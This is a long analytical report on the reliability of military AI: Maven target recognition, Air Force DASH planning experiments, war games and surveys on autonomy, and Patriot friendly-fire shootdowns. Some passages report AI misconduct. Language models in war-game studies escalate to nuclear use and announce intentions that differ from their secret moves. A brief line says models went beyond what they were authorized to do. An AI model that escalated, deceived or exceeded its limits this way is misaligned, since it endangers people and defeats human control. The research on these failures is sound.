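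The 90 percent figure was the program's estimate of its own accuracy, though people often retell the story as if it were the Air Force's belief. An error in the program's own estimate is more worrying for weapons. About 75 of every 100 identifications were wrong, compared with the 10 that the estimate implied. One obvious safeguard is to let a weapon fire only when its software's confidence score is very high. Here, a threshold of 85 percent would probably have let many of the mistakes through, because confidence stayed high when accuracy fell.

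Simpson blamed the training data. Cummings, the robotics professor who proposed certifying weapons in advance, calls such failures brittleness and traces them to training on too many images of one type or from one vantage point. Makers of self-driving cars can fix the problem by collecting more pictures of pedestrians, but militaries can't easily photograph Russian or Chinese missiles from every angle. Developers therefore increasingly generate artificial images from the real ones they have. A program trained that way still needs to be tested on real missiles, which are scarce.

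The trial is weak evidence about any current weapon because it involved one experimental program, Simpson's figure was approximate, and the report gives no sample size. It is useful as an example of a mechanism, and the later Maven failures in the Philippines and Ukraine suggest that the drop in accuracy was not a fluke.

No enemy had to plan the changes to the sensor or the surroundings in these cases. An enemy who knew how a program worked could look for the changes that reduced its accuracy most, then find new ones after its developers retrained it. Accuracy could be lower against such an enemy than in snow. A Ukrainian weapons maker told Air Force Times that autonomous targeting is effective in massive offensives "where targets are not camouflaged." Because he has an interest in selling such weapons, his admission about camouflage is more credible than his claim about effectiveness.

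### When soldiers switch the software off

Maven's first deployment is good evidence that unreliability can stop people from using a system. Robert Work, then the deputy defense secretary, wanted the software in real use by the end of 2017, and the team met that deadline in Somalia, where the software identified objects in drone video. Kraus writes that the special operations troops there found it useless and disconnected it. A contractor later helped them get some value from it, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. More than half of its detections were still wrong.

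Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports a much better figure for the same period, about 80 percent accuracy a week after combat trials began in the Middle East. The two figures may come from different places and measure different things. As the earlier base-rate example showed, software can classify most objects correctly and still be wrong in most of its alerts.

The troops in Somalia tolerated a false-alarm rate that would be unacceptable in a weapon, because a wrong alert only required them to look at the screen. Users can therefore come to value a system long before it's accurate enough to act alone. Maven's use then spread through the armed services. As a system's use spreads, human checks can also become less thorough. One officer used the words "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe approving the software's conclusions in quick succession.

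Users sometimes reject software for the opposite reason, because they expect it to fail. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that in earlier tests by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, at least one pilot turned off his cockpit AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. Neither case supports a general rule about soldiers, but Horowitz's argument about cautious commanders is strongest when people's own lives depend on the system, as they did in both cases.

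### Software and people as planners

The US Air Force has also compared how well software and people plan. In a series of experiments called DASH, developers build tools for battle managers, who decide which aircraft and weapons should go where. The tools suggest possible plans, or "courses of action," and a person chooses among them. These tests of decision-support systems measure a different skill from recognizing a tank.

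DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026) reports that the Air Force linked tools from different companies into a chain in May 2026. The first identified and categorized what appeared in the incoming data, the second matched it with available weapons and other capabilities, and the third produced plans. Six industry teams and one team of Air Force engineers took part. One battle manager said his team could complete five or six taskings in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the program behind the experiments, said data analysis was still under way but early trends showed much faster decisions.

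Neither the report on that experiment nor *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) gives the share of plans that were correct. The latter, a September account, concentrates on workload and on how the Air Force buys software. Accuracy matters more when tools are chained, because a later tool can build a sensible plan around an earlier tool's mistake. If three tools are each right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73 percent of the time.

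The last two of the three DASH experiments held in 2025 produced more figures on quality.

| Experiment | Task | Software | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Plan responses to unfamiliar problems | Under a minute; 97% of the best tool's plans usable | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans usable |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose weapons for identified targets | 10 plans in about 8 seconds; accuracy officially "on par" with people | 3 plans in about 16 minutes |

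The software's most impressive result came in DASH 3, where military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on problems that ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy ship. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, Henley counts a plan as good if it was viable and tactically valid. By that measure, the best tool scored 97 percent and typical human performance was 48 percent, so the figures do not compare typical software with typical people.

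Ohlund added several qualifications in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organizers deliberately gave people problems outside their normal training, put them under stress and gave them an hour. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, which the best software retained but people forgot. The company behind the best tool had also cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. In a real war, someone would have to redo this work whenever the situation changed.

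The two accounts also omit the number of plans behind the percentages. If the best tool had produced 33 plans with one bad one, its true success rate could plausibly be between 84 percent and nearly 100 percent. With 300 plans and the same share of bad ones, the range would be about 94 to 99 percent. Ohlund's team also divides making an executable plan into 13 steps, and the software performed only one. If each step succeeded 97 percent of the time and errors were independent, all 13 would succeed about 67 percent of the time. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

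DASH 2 used a more ordinary task, and the software was much faster than humans but no more accurate. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) calls the software's accuracy "on par with human performance" after two weeks of development. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the program, was more reserved, saying in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that some of the software's plans were not completely viable and that the errors were subtle. He gave The War Zone the example of a plan that chose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. Both accounts can be true if the human plans also had faults, as the 48 percent in DASH 3 suggests they might.

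Claude's example also makes the later 97 percent score less convincing, because DASH 3 did not fully include weather. Organizers added it by hand, through events such as airfield closures and delays, so a tool could have scored well in September without learning to avoid the kind of mistake Claude described from July.

Software can also produce more solutions than an officer has time to check. Two companies in DASH 2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. One algorithm in the experiment gave valid recommendations 70 percent of the time, and a single adjustment would have raised that to more than 90 percent. At 70 percent, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 invalid ones, and an officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need almost 17 hours to check them all. In practice the officer would look at only a few, probably chosen by software.

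Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the office for the Air Force's battle networks, prefers to keep AI to narrow uses in which people have a good idea of what the answer should look like. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, he explains that this lets operators second-guess the software. But in DASH 3, the software had its greatest advantage on problems that people found unfamiliar, and an officer who can't produce a sound plan for such a problem may not notice the flaws in the software's plan.

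### The case against language models in weapons

Maven's recognition failures involved computer vision. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar concern to every weapon that depends on modern machine learning. It describes a hypothetical weapon trained on many kinds of terrain but validated only in temperate Europe. Each round of adjustment improves its results in Europe, but its performance in the tropics may get worse without anyone noticing. The same concern applies to Maven's recovery in Ukraine, because better scores on Russian tanks in snow do not show how the retrained software would perform back in the Philippines.

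One proposal would apply stricter oversight to any military system that needs machine learning to function, in a way that creates risks such as misidentifying targets or performing worse in unfamiliar places. The system must also contribute, with some autonomy, to decisions about lethal force, even if it only advises a person who decides. An armed drone and a targeting assistant could both qualify, whereas the Pentagon's directive covers only the drone. Those making the proposal also argue that uncertainty can speed up deployment. Officials who do not know how well AI weapons work may overestimate them for fear of investing too little, and may look for a conflict in which to test them.

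Horowitz's objection is specific to large language models. In his interview with Schneider, he contrasts them with an image classifier trained on a very specific set of targets, such as Russian tanks. The classifier makes the same kind of judgment about each image, so testers can count its errors. It may still fail badly in snow, but they can measure that failure. A language model can produce almost any text or, with the right tools, a long series of actions, so testers must first decide what counts as an error. Horowitz says it is hard to work out how to do such testing for weapons, which is one reason he doubts that these models would pass the Pentagon's review.

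A practical obstacle, Horowitz adds, is that an autonomous weapon generally has no data link, so it can't consult a model in a distant data center and would have to run the model itself. As far as he knew, the Pentagon was not trying to build weapons of this kind, and Anthropic's concern was about a possible future request.

Manson said that in January 2026 the Pentagon launched a $100 million contest for voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, and that many companies that make language models entered. A language model in such a swarm might translate a commander's words into instructions while a separate classifier recognized the targets. The language model would never choose a target, but if it got the boundary of the permitted area wrong, it could send every drone to the wrong place.

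Khlaaf objects more broadly that language models hallucinate, or invent false outputs, because they work by probability. She also argues that they are unlikely to solve problems unlike those in their training data, and that war constantly produces such problems. The Air Force observed no hallucinations in DASH 3, which is limited evidence against her argument. Developers had designed their tools to reduce the risk, partly by giving them a fixed set of checked data. Even if observers had found no hallucinations in 100 plans, the true rate could be as high as 3 percent. Ohlund himself remained wary of language models that lack training in military jargon.

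### How much newer models change

Amodei's February 2026 statement was about the AI systems available then, and models have improved quickly since. Progress weakens some objections more than others. If a newer model makes fewer errors on a task, the old error rates no longer count against it. The planning experiments also suggest that developers can build useful tools in weeks when they have clean data and a narrow problem.

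Horowitz's objection about testing is harder to overcome with a better model, because a new version needs new evidence and a more capable model gives testers more behavior to examine. If the model is more capable because it is larger, it may also be harder to fit on a drone. Higher scores on general tests would not show how often the model misreads an order when a sensor has failed and an enemy is feeding it false information.

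In September 2026, AI developers were still finding that their models went beyond what they were authorized to do. Those findings did not come from weapons trials, so they do not provide a failure rate for drones. But a weapon's limits include the area it may search, the targets it may attack and any order to stop, and a model that plans better could do more damage if it ignored one of these limits.

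Better language models are likely to affect military planning sooner than weapons control. A planning tool can run in a data center, and an officer has time, at least in principle, to reject a bad suggestion. The Pentagon could therefore adopt newer models for planning while still judging them unfit to control a weapon. Khlaaf would object that an officer who trusts the tool too much provides little protection against its bad suggestions.

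## War games and survey experiments

In a war game, players work through an imagined crisis and researchers record what they decide. In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups slightly different versions of a scenario and compare their answers. Both methods are useful here because no two governments with large autonomous forces have yet faced each other in a crisis. A game can show how a group debates and reaches a decision, but it usually involves few players. A survey can show whether a single detail, such as a weapon's error rate, changes the average answer, but respondents decide alone, in a few minutes, and face no consequences if they are wrong.

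### Games played by people

The best-known war game about autonomy is in RAND's 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. In the game, China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all sides had autonomous systems. Yuna Wong, the report's lead author, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed could make a conflict escalate at machine speed. The machines escalated in ways that people did not expect and could not manage. Wong said "it was a different game" after the fighting began to kill people, because the team had speculated that robots might destroy only each other and that nobody would care.

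Players also signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. A government that raises a weapon's autonomy to impress a rival is basing the decision on competition rather than on the weapon's reliability in tests. RAND also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones.

The study was exploratory and drew on one game, whose designers had to decide how its imaginary machines behave. It can therefore show that escalation at machine speed is plausible, but not how likely it is. The same limit applies to *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (2020), for which Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues changed the rules and combat statistics of a commercial tabletop game to include remotely operated and fully autonomous vehicles. Players of such a game can learn how to fight with a vehicle that misses a given share of its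 shots, but the designers have to assume that share.

In *Wargame of Drones*, MIT political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran the same game with seven teams, changing only whether the aircraft in the scenario was a drone or a crewed plane. In the game, a fictional country, Katunia, shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of a US ally. The teams, made up of 28 people with military experience, each had 30 minutes to recommend a response. Lin-Greenberg told four teams that the aircraft was a Predator drone and the other three that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died.

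All three teams that lost a crewed aircraft recommended a military strike, and none of the four that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams recommending strikes were exactly the three that had lost a crew. The discussions help explain the result. A player whose team had lost a drone joked, "Where do you bury the survivors?", while an Army colonel on a team that had lost a crew declared that "the gloves are off." The drone teams still worried about looking weak and proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts or a show of force. The teams that chose strikes tried to limit them, for example by choosing targets where few people would die.

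Lin-Greenberg then gave a similar scenario to 158 US military officers in a survey experiment. They too chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived. The two studies support each other well because the survey had enough people to rule out a chance result and the game recorded the players' reasons.

His drones were remotely piloted, but the restraint probably extends to autonomous ones, since nobody is aboard either kind. His game is much weaker evidence about how people would respond to an autonomous weapon that killed someone by mistake, because the drone in his game was the target and never fired. RAND's game suggests that human deaths would change how people respond, whatever caused the deaths. The results of the two games are therefore more alike than their headline findings suggest. Players accepted the loss of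 machines calmly and became much more willing to escalate when people died.

Restraint after each incident does not necessarily mean fewer wars. *The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg 2025) argues that drones make conflict more frequent but each operation less likely to grow into a wider war. If drones tripled the number of incidents and halved the chance that each one escalates, the expected number of escalations would rise by half. Willingness to lose drones also weakens Horowitz's argument that militaries insist on weapons that work. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one team agreed, and a commander who can accept losing a drone has less reason to demand that it rarely fails.

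### Games played by language models

Researchers can run many more war games if language models play them. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), put five models in charge of simulated nations. The models, which included GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, are now several generations old. According to a summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), most models escalated, some began arms races, and a few runs ended in nuclear use. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

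Newer models have not behaved more peacefully in every game. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action that did not have to match it. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model played six games against each rival and both sides of one game against itself, so it played a leader 14 times. The table gives his percentages as counts.

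| Model | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Reached the level of a strategic nuclear threat | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

The games show that all three models often went nuclear in this setting, but 14 cases are too few to show which was the most dangerous. Even if every case were independent, 12 in 14 would fit a true rate anywhere from about 57 to 98 percent, and 9 in 14 would fit a rate from 35 to 87 percent.

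GPT-5.2's behavior differed most between open-ended games and games with a deadline. It reached the tactical level in only 1 of its 6 cases without a deadline but in all 8 with one, and its win rate rose from zero to 75 percent. A developer who had tested it only in open-ended games would have thought it cautious. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

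Threats usually failed in these games. Opponents backed down a step after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

The simulation also included accidents, in which the program replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one and only that player knew it was a mistake. At least one accident happened in 86 percent of the games. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars began this way, after it had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a large but limited nuclear campaign in the other. These accidents are the closest the simulation comes to a malfunctioning weapon. Those two were disastrous because GPT-5.2 had already escalated so far. A side that escalates to that point has no room for error, so it needs very reliable machines.

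In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got a different result when they had language models play two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The models found ways to avoid war, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suggest that the goals written into a game may cause the escalation, while other researchers blame training texts full of coercive strategy. League and Dawson's experiment can't settle the matter, because it had only three setups with a few runs each. It also let models write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, which may have affected the results as much as the goals did.

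Small changes in wording also affect what models recommend. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, placed nine models at the same point in a game between two fictional countries and varied only the language. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. The rules favored launching, because only one country had nuclear weapons and using them won the game. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part when the choice was presented as a move in an academic game. Results from such games may therefore not apply when a model treats the question as real.

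### Why these games say more about models than about states

Government decisions pass through ministers, officers and advisers who know their country and may have to live with the war they start. These people argue, delay and sometimes disobey. A language model works only from a prompt and a set of permitted moves, and has nothing at stake in a nuclear exchange. According to Payne, Max Lamparth and colleagues had earlier compared models directly with national security experts in a US–China crisis scenario. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their behavior depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario.

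League and Dawson argue that running the games thousands of times would not remove the models' bias and would only give a precise but wrong answer. To measure the bias, researchers need something outside the model to compare it with, and no two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war. Models may also repeat history instead of reasoning about the situation in the game. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened.

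Language models differ even when asked directly about an arms race. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 1,535 short scenarios, about a third of them prisoner's dilemmas. In one of these dilemmas, a defense minister must choose between verifiable limits on autonomous weapons and rapid deployment while a rival faces the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose limits and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate. Across all the prisoner's dilemmas, Opus 4.5 cooperated in 98 percent of cases, GPT-5.2 in 59 percent and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2 percent. These results don't show which choice a real minister would make. They may not describe current models for long either, since the providers withdrew two of the 15 before the researchers could repeat their tests.

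These games are still useful as tests of software that might advise a government. A model is not robust if it recommends restraint in one language and a nuclear strike in another, or if its advice changes when someone rewords the question. If several headquarters use the same model, they may receive the same bad advice at the same time, which is another form of the common-mode problem.

### Does reliability change people's minds?

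Survey experiments can test the central dispute more directly, because researchers can tell people how often a weapon makes mistakes and see whether their support changes. In their 2024 article *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka did this with a large sample of Americans. They found that attitudes to autonomous weapons depended significantly on whether people thought the weapons were more or less prone to error than human-operated ones. They found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity increased opposition. Much of the public's resistance may therefore weaken if the weapons become more accurate.

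In two survey experiments published in 2016, Horowitz found that Americans became significantly more supportive of developing autonomous weapons when they feared that other countries or armed groups were developing them. They also became much more willing to use the weapons if doing so would protect American troops.

Both sides of the dispute can find support in this evidence, since fear of error reduces approval and fear of a rival increases it. But separate experiments cannot show which effect is stronger when both fears are present. A better test would divide respondents into four groups, varying whether the weapon is reliable and whether a rival has one. It could show whether people care less about reliability when a rival has the weapon. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a ten-point change in the effect of reliability, researchers would need roughly 800 people in each group.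 That is affordable in a public survey, but it is about 20 times the number of officers Lin-Greenberg recruited.

Even a perfect survey would leave out much of the real decision. Respondents are told the error rate and have no reason to doubt it, whereas a defense ministry has to estimate it from a limited number of trials while the manufacturer and the generals press for a favorable answer. The public also does not decide what the army buys. Public opinion does place a political limit on governments, and these experiments suggest that this limit can change.

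People may also support a technology they do not trust. Sarah Kreps, Julie George, Paul Lushenko and Adi Rao reported in 2023 that Americans supported the use of AI technologies, including armed drones, more than they trusted them, and called this a trust paradox. The finding counts against the idea that doubts about reliability are enough to stop deployment.

### Officers' trust and automation bias

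Lushenko, a US Army officer, has also surveyed officers at American war colleges. Their trust in AI-enabled weapons depended on what the weapon was for, how effective they expected it to be and what oversight applied. Their answers are better evidence of how the military might behave than public opinion is, since such officers go on to command units and advise on what to buy. The answers also fit Horowitz's view that professionals care whether a weapon works.

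The views on trust that officers express in a classroom may still not match how they act at a screen. An officer can sincerely call for careful oversight and then approve a long list of targets without checking them, as happened with Maven. To study that behavior, researchers have to measure automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants.

Horowitz and Lauren Kahn measured over-reliance on AI in a 2024 study of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice from a person or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this bias leveled off among those who knew the most. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task and whether the researchers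 had described the adviser as highly competent.

If soldiers behave similarly, a short introductory course could make them worse at supervising a weapon than no course at all. The pattern also resembles Horowitz's account of early overconfidence in a technology, though he describes changes over time. The experiment compares different people at one moment, so it cannot show that the same person passes through all the stages.

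The bias matters because many proposals for using unreliable software depend on a human check. Suppose a program wrongly proposes 10 targets in every 100, and an officer who examines each proposal catches eight of them and misses two. If the officer accepts half the proposals without looking, he will catch about four and miss six. The number of wrong attacks triples, although the software is no less accurate. The experiment does not show how much real officers would defer to the software. Most participants were civilians, and a wrong answer harmed nobody, which might make people more careless or more willing to overrule the machine than they would be in combat.

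### Where games and surveys disagree

In a 2025 study, Joshua Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable. They presented British members of parliament and samples of the British public with a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia. Threats that relied on an automated launch system could seem more credible and make people more willing to back down. Payne says the likely reason is reduced human control, which fits Schelling's idea that a threat can gain force when whoever made it can no longer easily call it off. Schwartz and Horowitz consider such systems extremely dangerous and do not recommend them.

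This can be reconciled with RAND's conclusion that crewed forces may deter better, because a crew and an automatic launcher can both make retaliation harder to avoid. Lin-Greenberg's teams wanted to strike back after Americans died, so a rival has reason to fear shooting at a crewed aircraft. It has less reason to fear shooting at a drone, unless it believes that a machine will retaliate without human approval. On this reading, uncrewed weapons deter poorly when their owner can easily ignore the loss. Automation helps by removing that choice, but it also removes the chance to stop a mistaken launch.

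Payne's simulations are harder to reconcile with the survey, because nuclear threats in them usually provoked escalation. His players were language models, which might be reason enough to prefer the human answers. But the survey is also limited, because respondents react to a threat only once, whereas a government that backs down must then face its voters and its rival. In a longer game, a player who gives way once may decide to resist the next threat.

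Averages of individual answers can also miss how a group reaches a decision. On one of Lin-Greenberg's teams that had lost a crew, an Air Force cyber officer argued for positioning forces and using them only if Katunia did not change its behavior. His colleagues overruled him and insisted on an immediate strike. Another officer wanted to destroy a whole company of missile sites, but the team settled on one site. In a survey, the cyber officer's answer would have moved the average toward restraint, but in the game his team still recommended an attack.

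## Weapons in combat: what has been fielded and how it has failed

Automatic weapons have been in service for more than 40 years, and official inquiries have examined some of their worst mistakes. These are real failures, whereas the designers of a war game have to assume how often a machine will fail, but there is usually no good count of failures in combat.

### Why militaries accept automatic defenses

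A missile that skims the sea toward a ship may come into view less than a minute before it hits. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has used since 1980, can therefore find, track and fire at incoming objects without waiting for a sailor to approve each shot. The Aegis combat system on American cruisers and destroyers also has an automatic mode, and so does Patriot, the US Army's main ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In that mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. When operating automatically, all three meet the Pentagon's definition of operator-supervised autonomous weapons.

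Militaries tolerate this because of how and where they use the weapons. Few harmless objects fly toward a warship at the speed of a missile, so during an attack on the open sea most of what a Phalanx picks out is a target. The gun sits next to the people it protects, who can keep friendly aircraft out of its way and switch it off in port. But other ships can be in the line of fire. In February 1991, the battleship *Missouri* released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar, in response to an Iraqi missile attack. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate fired at the chaff, and four rounds hit the *Missouri*.

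Radar-seeking missiles such as HARM and the Harpy also have a narrow target, since very few objects on a battlefield give off signals like those of an air defense radar. The signal does not always show whose radar it is, so a narrow target may not prevent a strike on a friendly radar that a pilot has misidentified. In Iraq in 2003, a US pilot fired a radar-seeking missile at a friendly Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site, according to a Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board (2005).

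### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything on its radar would be hostile. Patriot works in lower, busier airspace. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years as an Army psychologist who studied how crews use the system. He and his colleagues found in early studies that the automatic mode was too unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations to use against aircraft. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use that mode.

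During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles came in too fast for a person to direct each step of an interception, so Patriot crews switched to automatic mode. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft but no shootdowns, and the Army became very confident in Patriot. By Hawley's account, the Army then used less experienced crews and trained them less. He warned of the dangers in a 1992 paper and urged caution on the people who developed the system and its training, without success.

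Concern about reliability restricted the automatic mode for about seven years, until an enemy fielded a weapon that crews could not stop without it. This supports the view that competition overrides unreliability. But the Army had a good reason to switch the mode on in 1991. Its worse mistake was to treat one war in which the system shot down no friendly aircraft as proof that the mode was safe.

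The first shootdown came early on March 23, 2003, local time, when a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait at about 18,000 feet after a mission over Iraq. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the Royal Air Force inquiry's findings. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars, heading straight at the battery. The computer recognized such missiles partly by their flight path. Its criteria were very broad, covering many types from around the world, and the descending Tornado met them.

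An aircraft can normally identify itself through IFF (identification friend or foe) by replying automatically to a coded radio signal. The battery sent its encrypted signal and got no answer. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had found the system working before the engines started, but there is no firm evidence that it replied to anyone during the flight. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, which the battery had not loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

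The crew had about one minute to decide. It had been trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, with little time spent on false alarms. It launched a missile, and both men in the Tornado died. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have changed its classification as the aircraft's path changed. The crew had followed its rules of engagement, which the inquiry judged too weak to protect friendly aircraft. The inquiry named eight contributory factors, and Caplin (2004), a junior defense minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

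One of the eight factors was "autonomous" operation of the battery. The inquiry used the word to mean that the battery was working on its own, cut off from the wider network. A person still decided to launch, so a reader searching for accidents with autonomous weapons could easily misread this one.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that there would be a second look before any launch, but the system stayed in automatic mode. Hawley describes how this safeguard failed in April, when electromagnetic interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to "bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. In the last part of its flight, the interceptor used its own seeker to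 search for the nonexistent missile, and it found and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

US Central Command's official finding attributed more of the mistake to people. It concluded that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command center had all mistaken the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew it had fired on an aircraft. There was no Iraqi missile in either account, but the two suggest different remedies. Better training might have helped operators recognize a real aircraft, whereas an officer who thinks he is only preparing to fire needs a clearer link between his order and what the machine does. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the missile after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what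 the Army trained them to do.

### A successful weapon with a high share of wrong shots

Patriot did very well at its assigned mission. The Defense Science Board found that it engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, eight successfully and the ninth probably so. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces, and the panel called missile defense in the war "a substantial success."

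Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days, so the two shootdowns amount to one per 20,500 sorties. Hawley instead counts them as two of the 11 times that Patriot engaged a target it had classified as a missile, or 18 percent. The first figure measures the danger to a pilot on one flight, while the second measures how often a decision to fire was wrong. There were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile, so even a tiny rate of misidentification made friendly aircraft a large share of the targets fired on, as in the earlier example of the classifier with few real targets.

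The panel concluded that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but were a poor match for the war in Iraq. It recommended giving operators more control, creating safe corridors for returning aircraft and repairing the encrypted IFF system, which had "performed very poorly." The IFF system had failed in the same way in many exercises, and the panel was puzzled that the fault had never attracted enough support for a lasting repair. This case is hard to reconcile with Horowitz's argument that militaries insist on weapons that work, because the armed forces knew about the fault and it endangered their own pilots.

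### What changed after the shootdowns

The quickest change came after the second shootdown, when the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing, even in self-defense, without approval from its own controllers. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to request approval. Patriot fired no more missiles in that campaign, and luckily Iraq fired none that Patriot needed to stop. The Air Force still held the authority over Patriot fire when Hawley wrote in 2017.

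The Army also added checks before a launch and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended that all aircrews test their IFF with a controller after takeoff, and that cockpits show a warning for every kind of IFF failure. But Hawley reports that the Army did not lengthen training by much and still moved people to other jobs before they became experts. In later tests of new Patriot software, crews kept making similar mistakes, particularly when events departed from the script.

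The Army had no substitute for Patriot against ballistic missiles and kept it in service. The panel expected it to remain the main defense for many years. Unreliability in air defenses has most often changed who could authorize a shot and when crews could use a given mode, without removing the weapon from service.

Hawley's experience also weakens the idea that a supervisor makes an automatic weapon safe. A person who watches a screen for hours while nothing happens will be slow to notice a rare error and even slower to understand it. In his words, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system." He does not oppose such weapons, and he thinks they are necessary to defend against a mass ballistic missile attack. He wants crews to learn from experience when to trust the machine, which takes longer than the Army has usually allowed.

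### Friendly fire with people in charge

People have made very similar mistakes when they controlled each shot. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defense, examines the Patriot cases together with three cases in which air defenses destroyed airliners. In the earliest of the three, in 1988, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but sailors reported that it was diving toward them. Trusting Aegis more would have helped this crew, unlike the Patriot crew, who trusted their system too much.

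In December 2024, in a case much like the Tornado's, the US Navy cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two F/A-18s returning from a mission to their aircraft carrier, the *Harry S. Truman*. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the Navy's investigation. The cruiser was protecting the carrier in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces in Yemen had tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times. The first missile destroyed one jet after its crew had ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The cruiser had also targeted a third jet.

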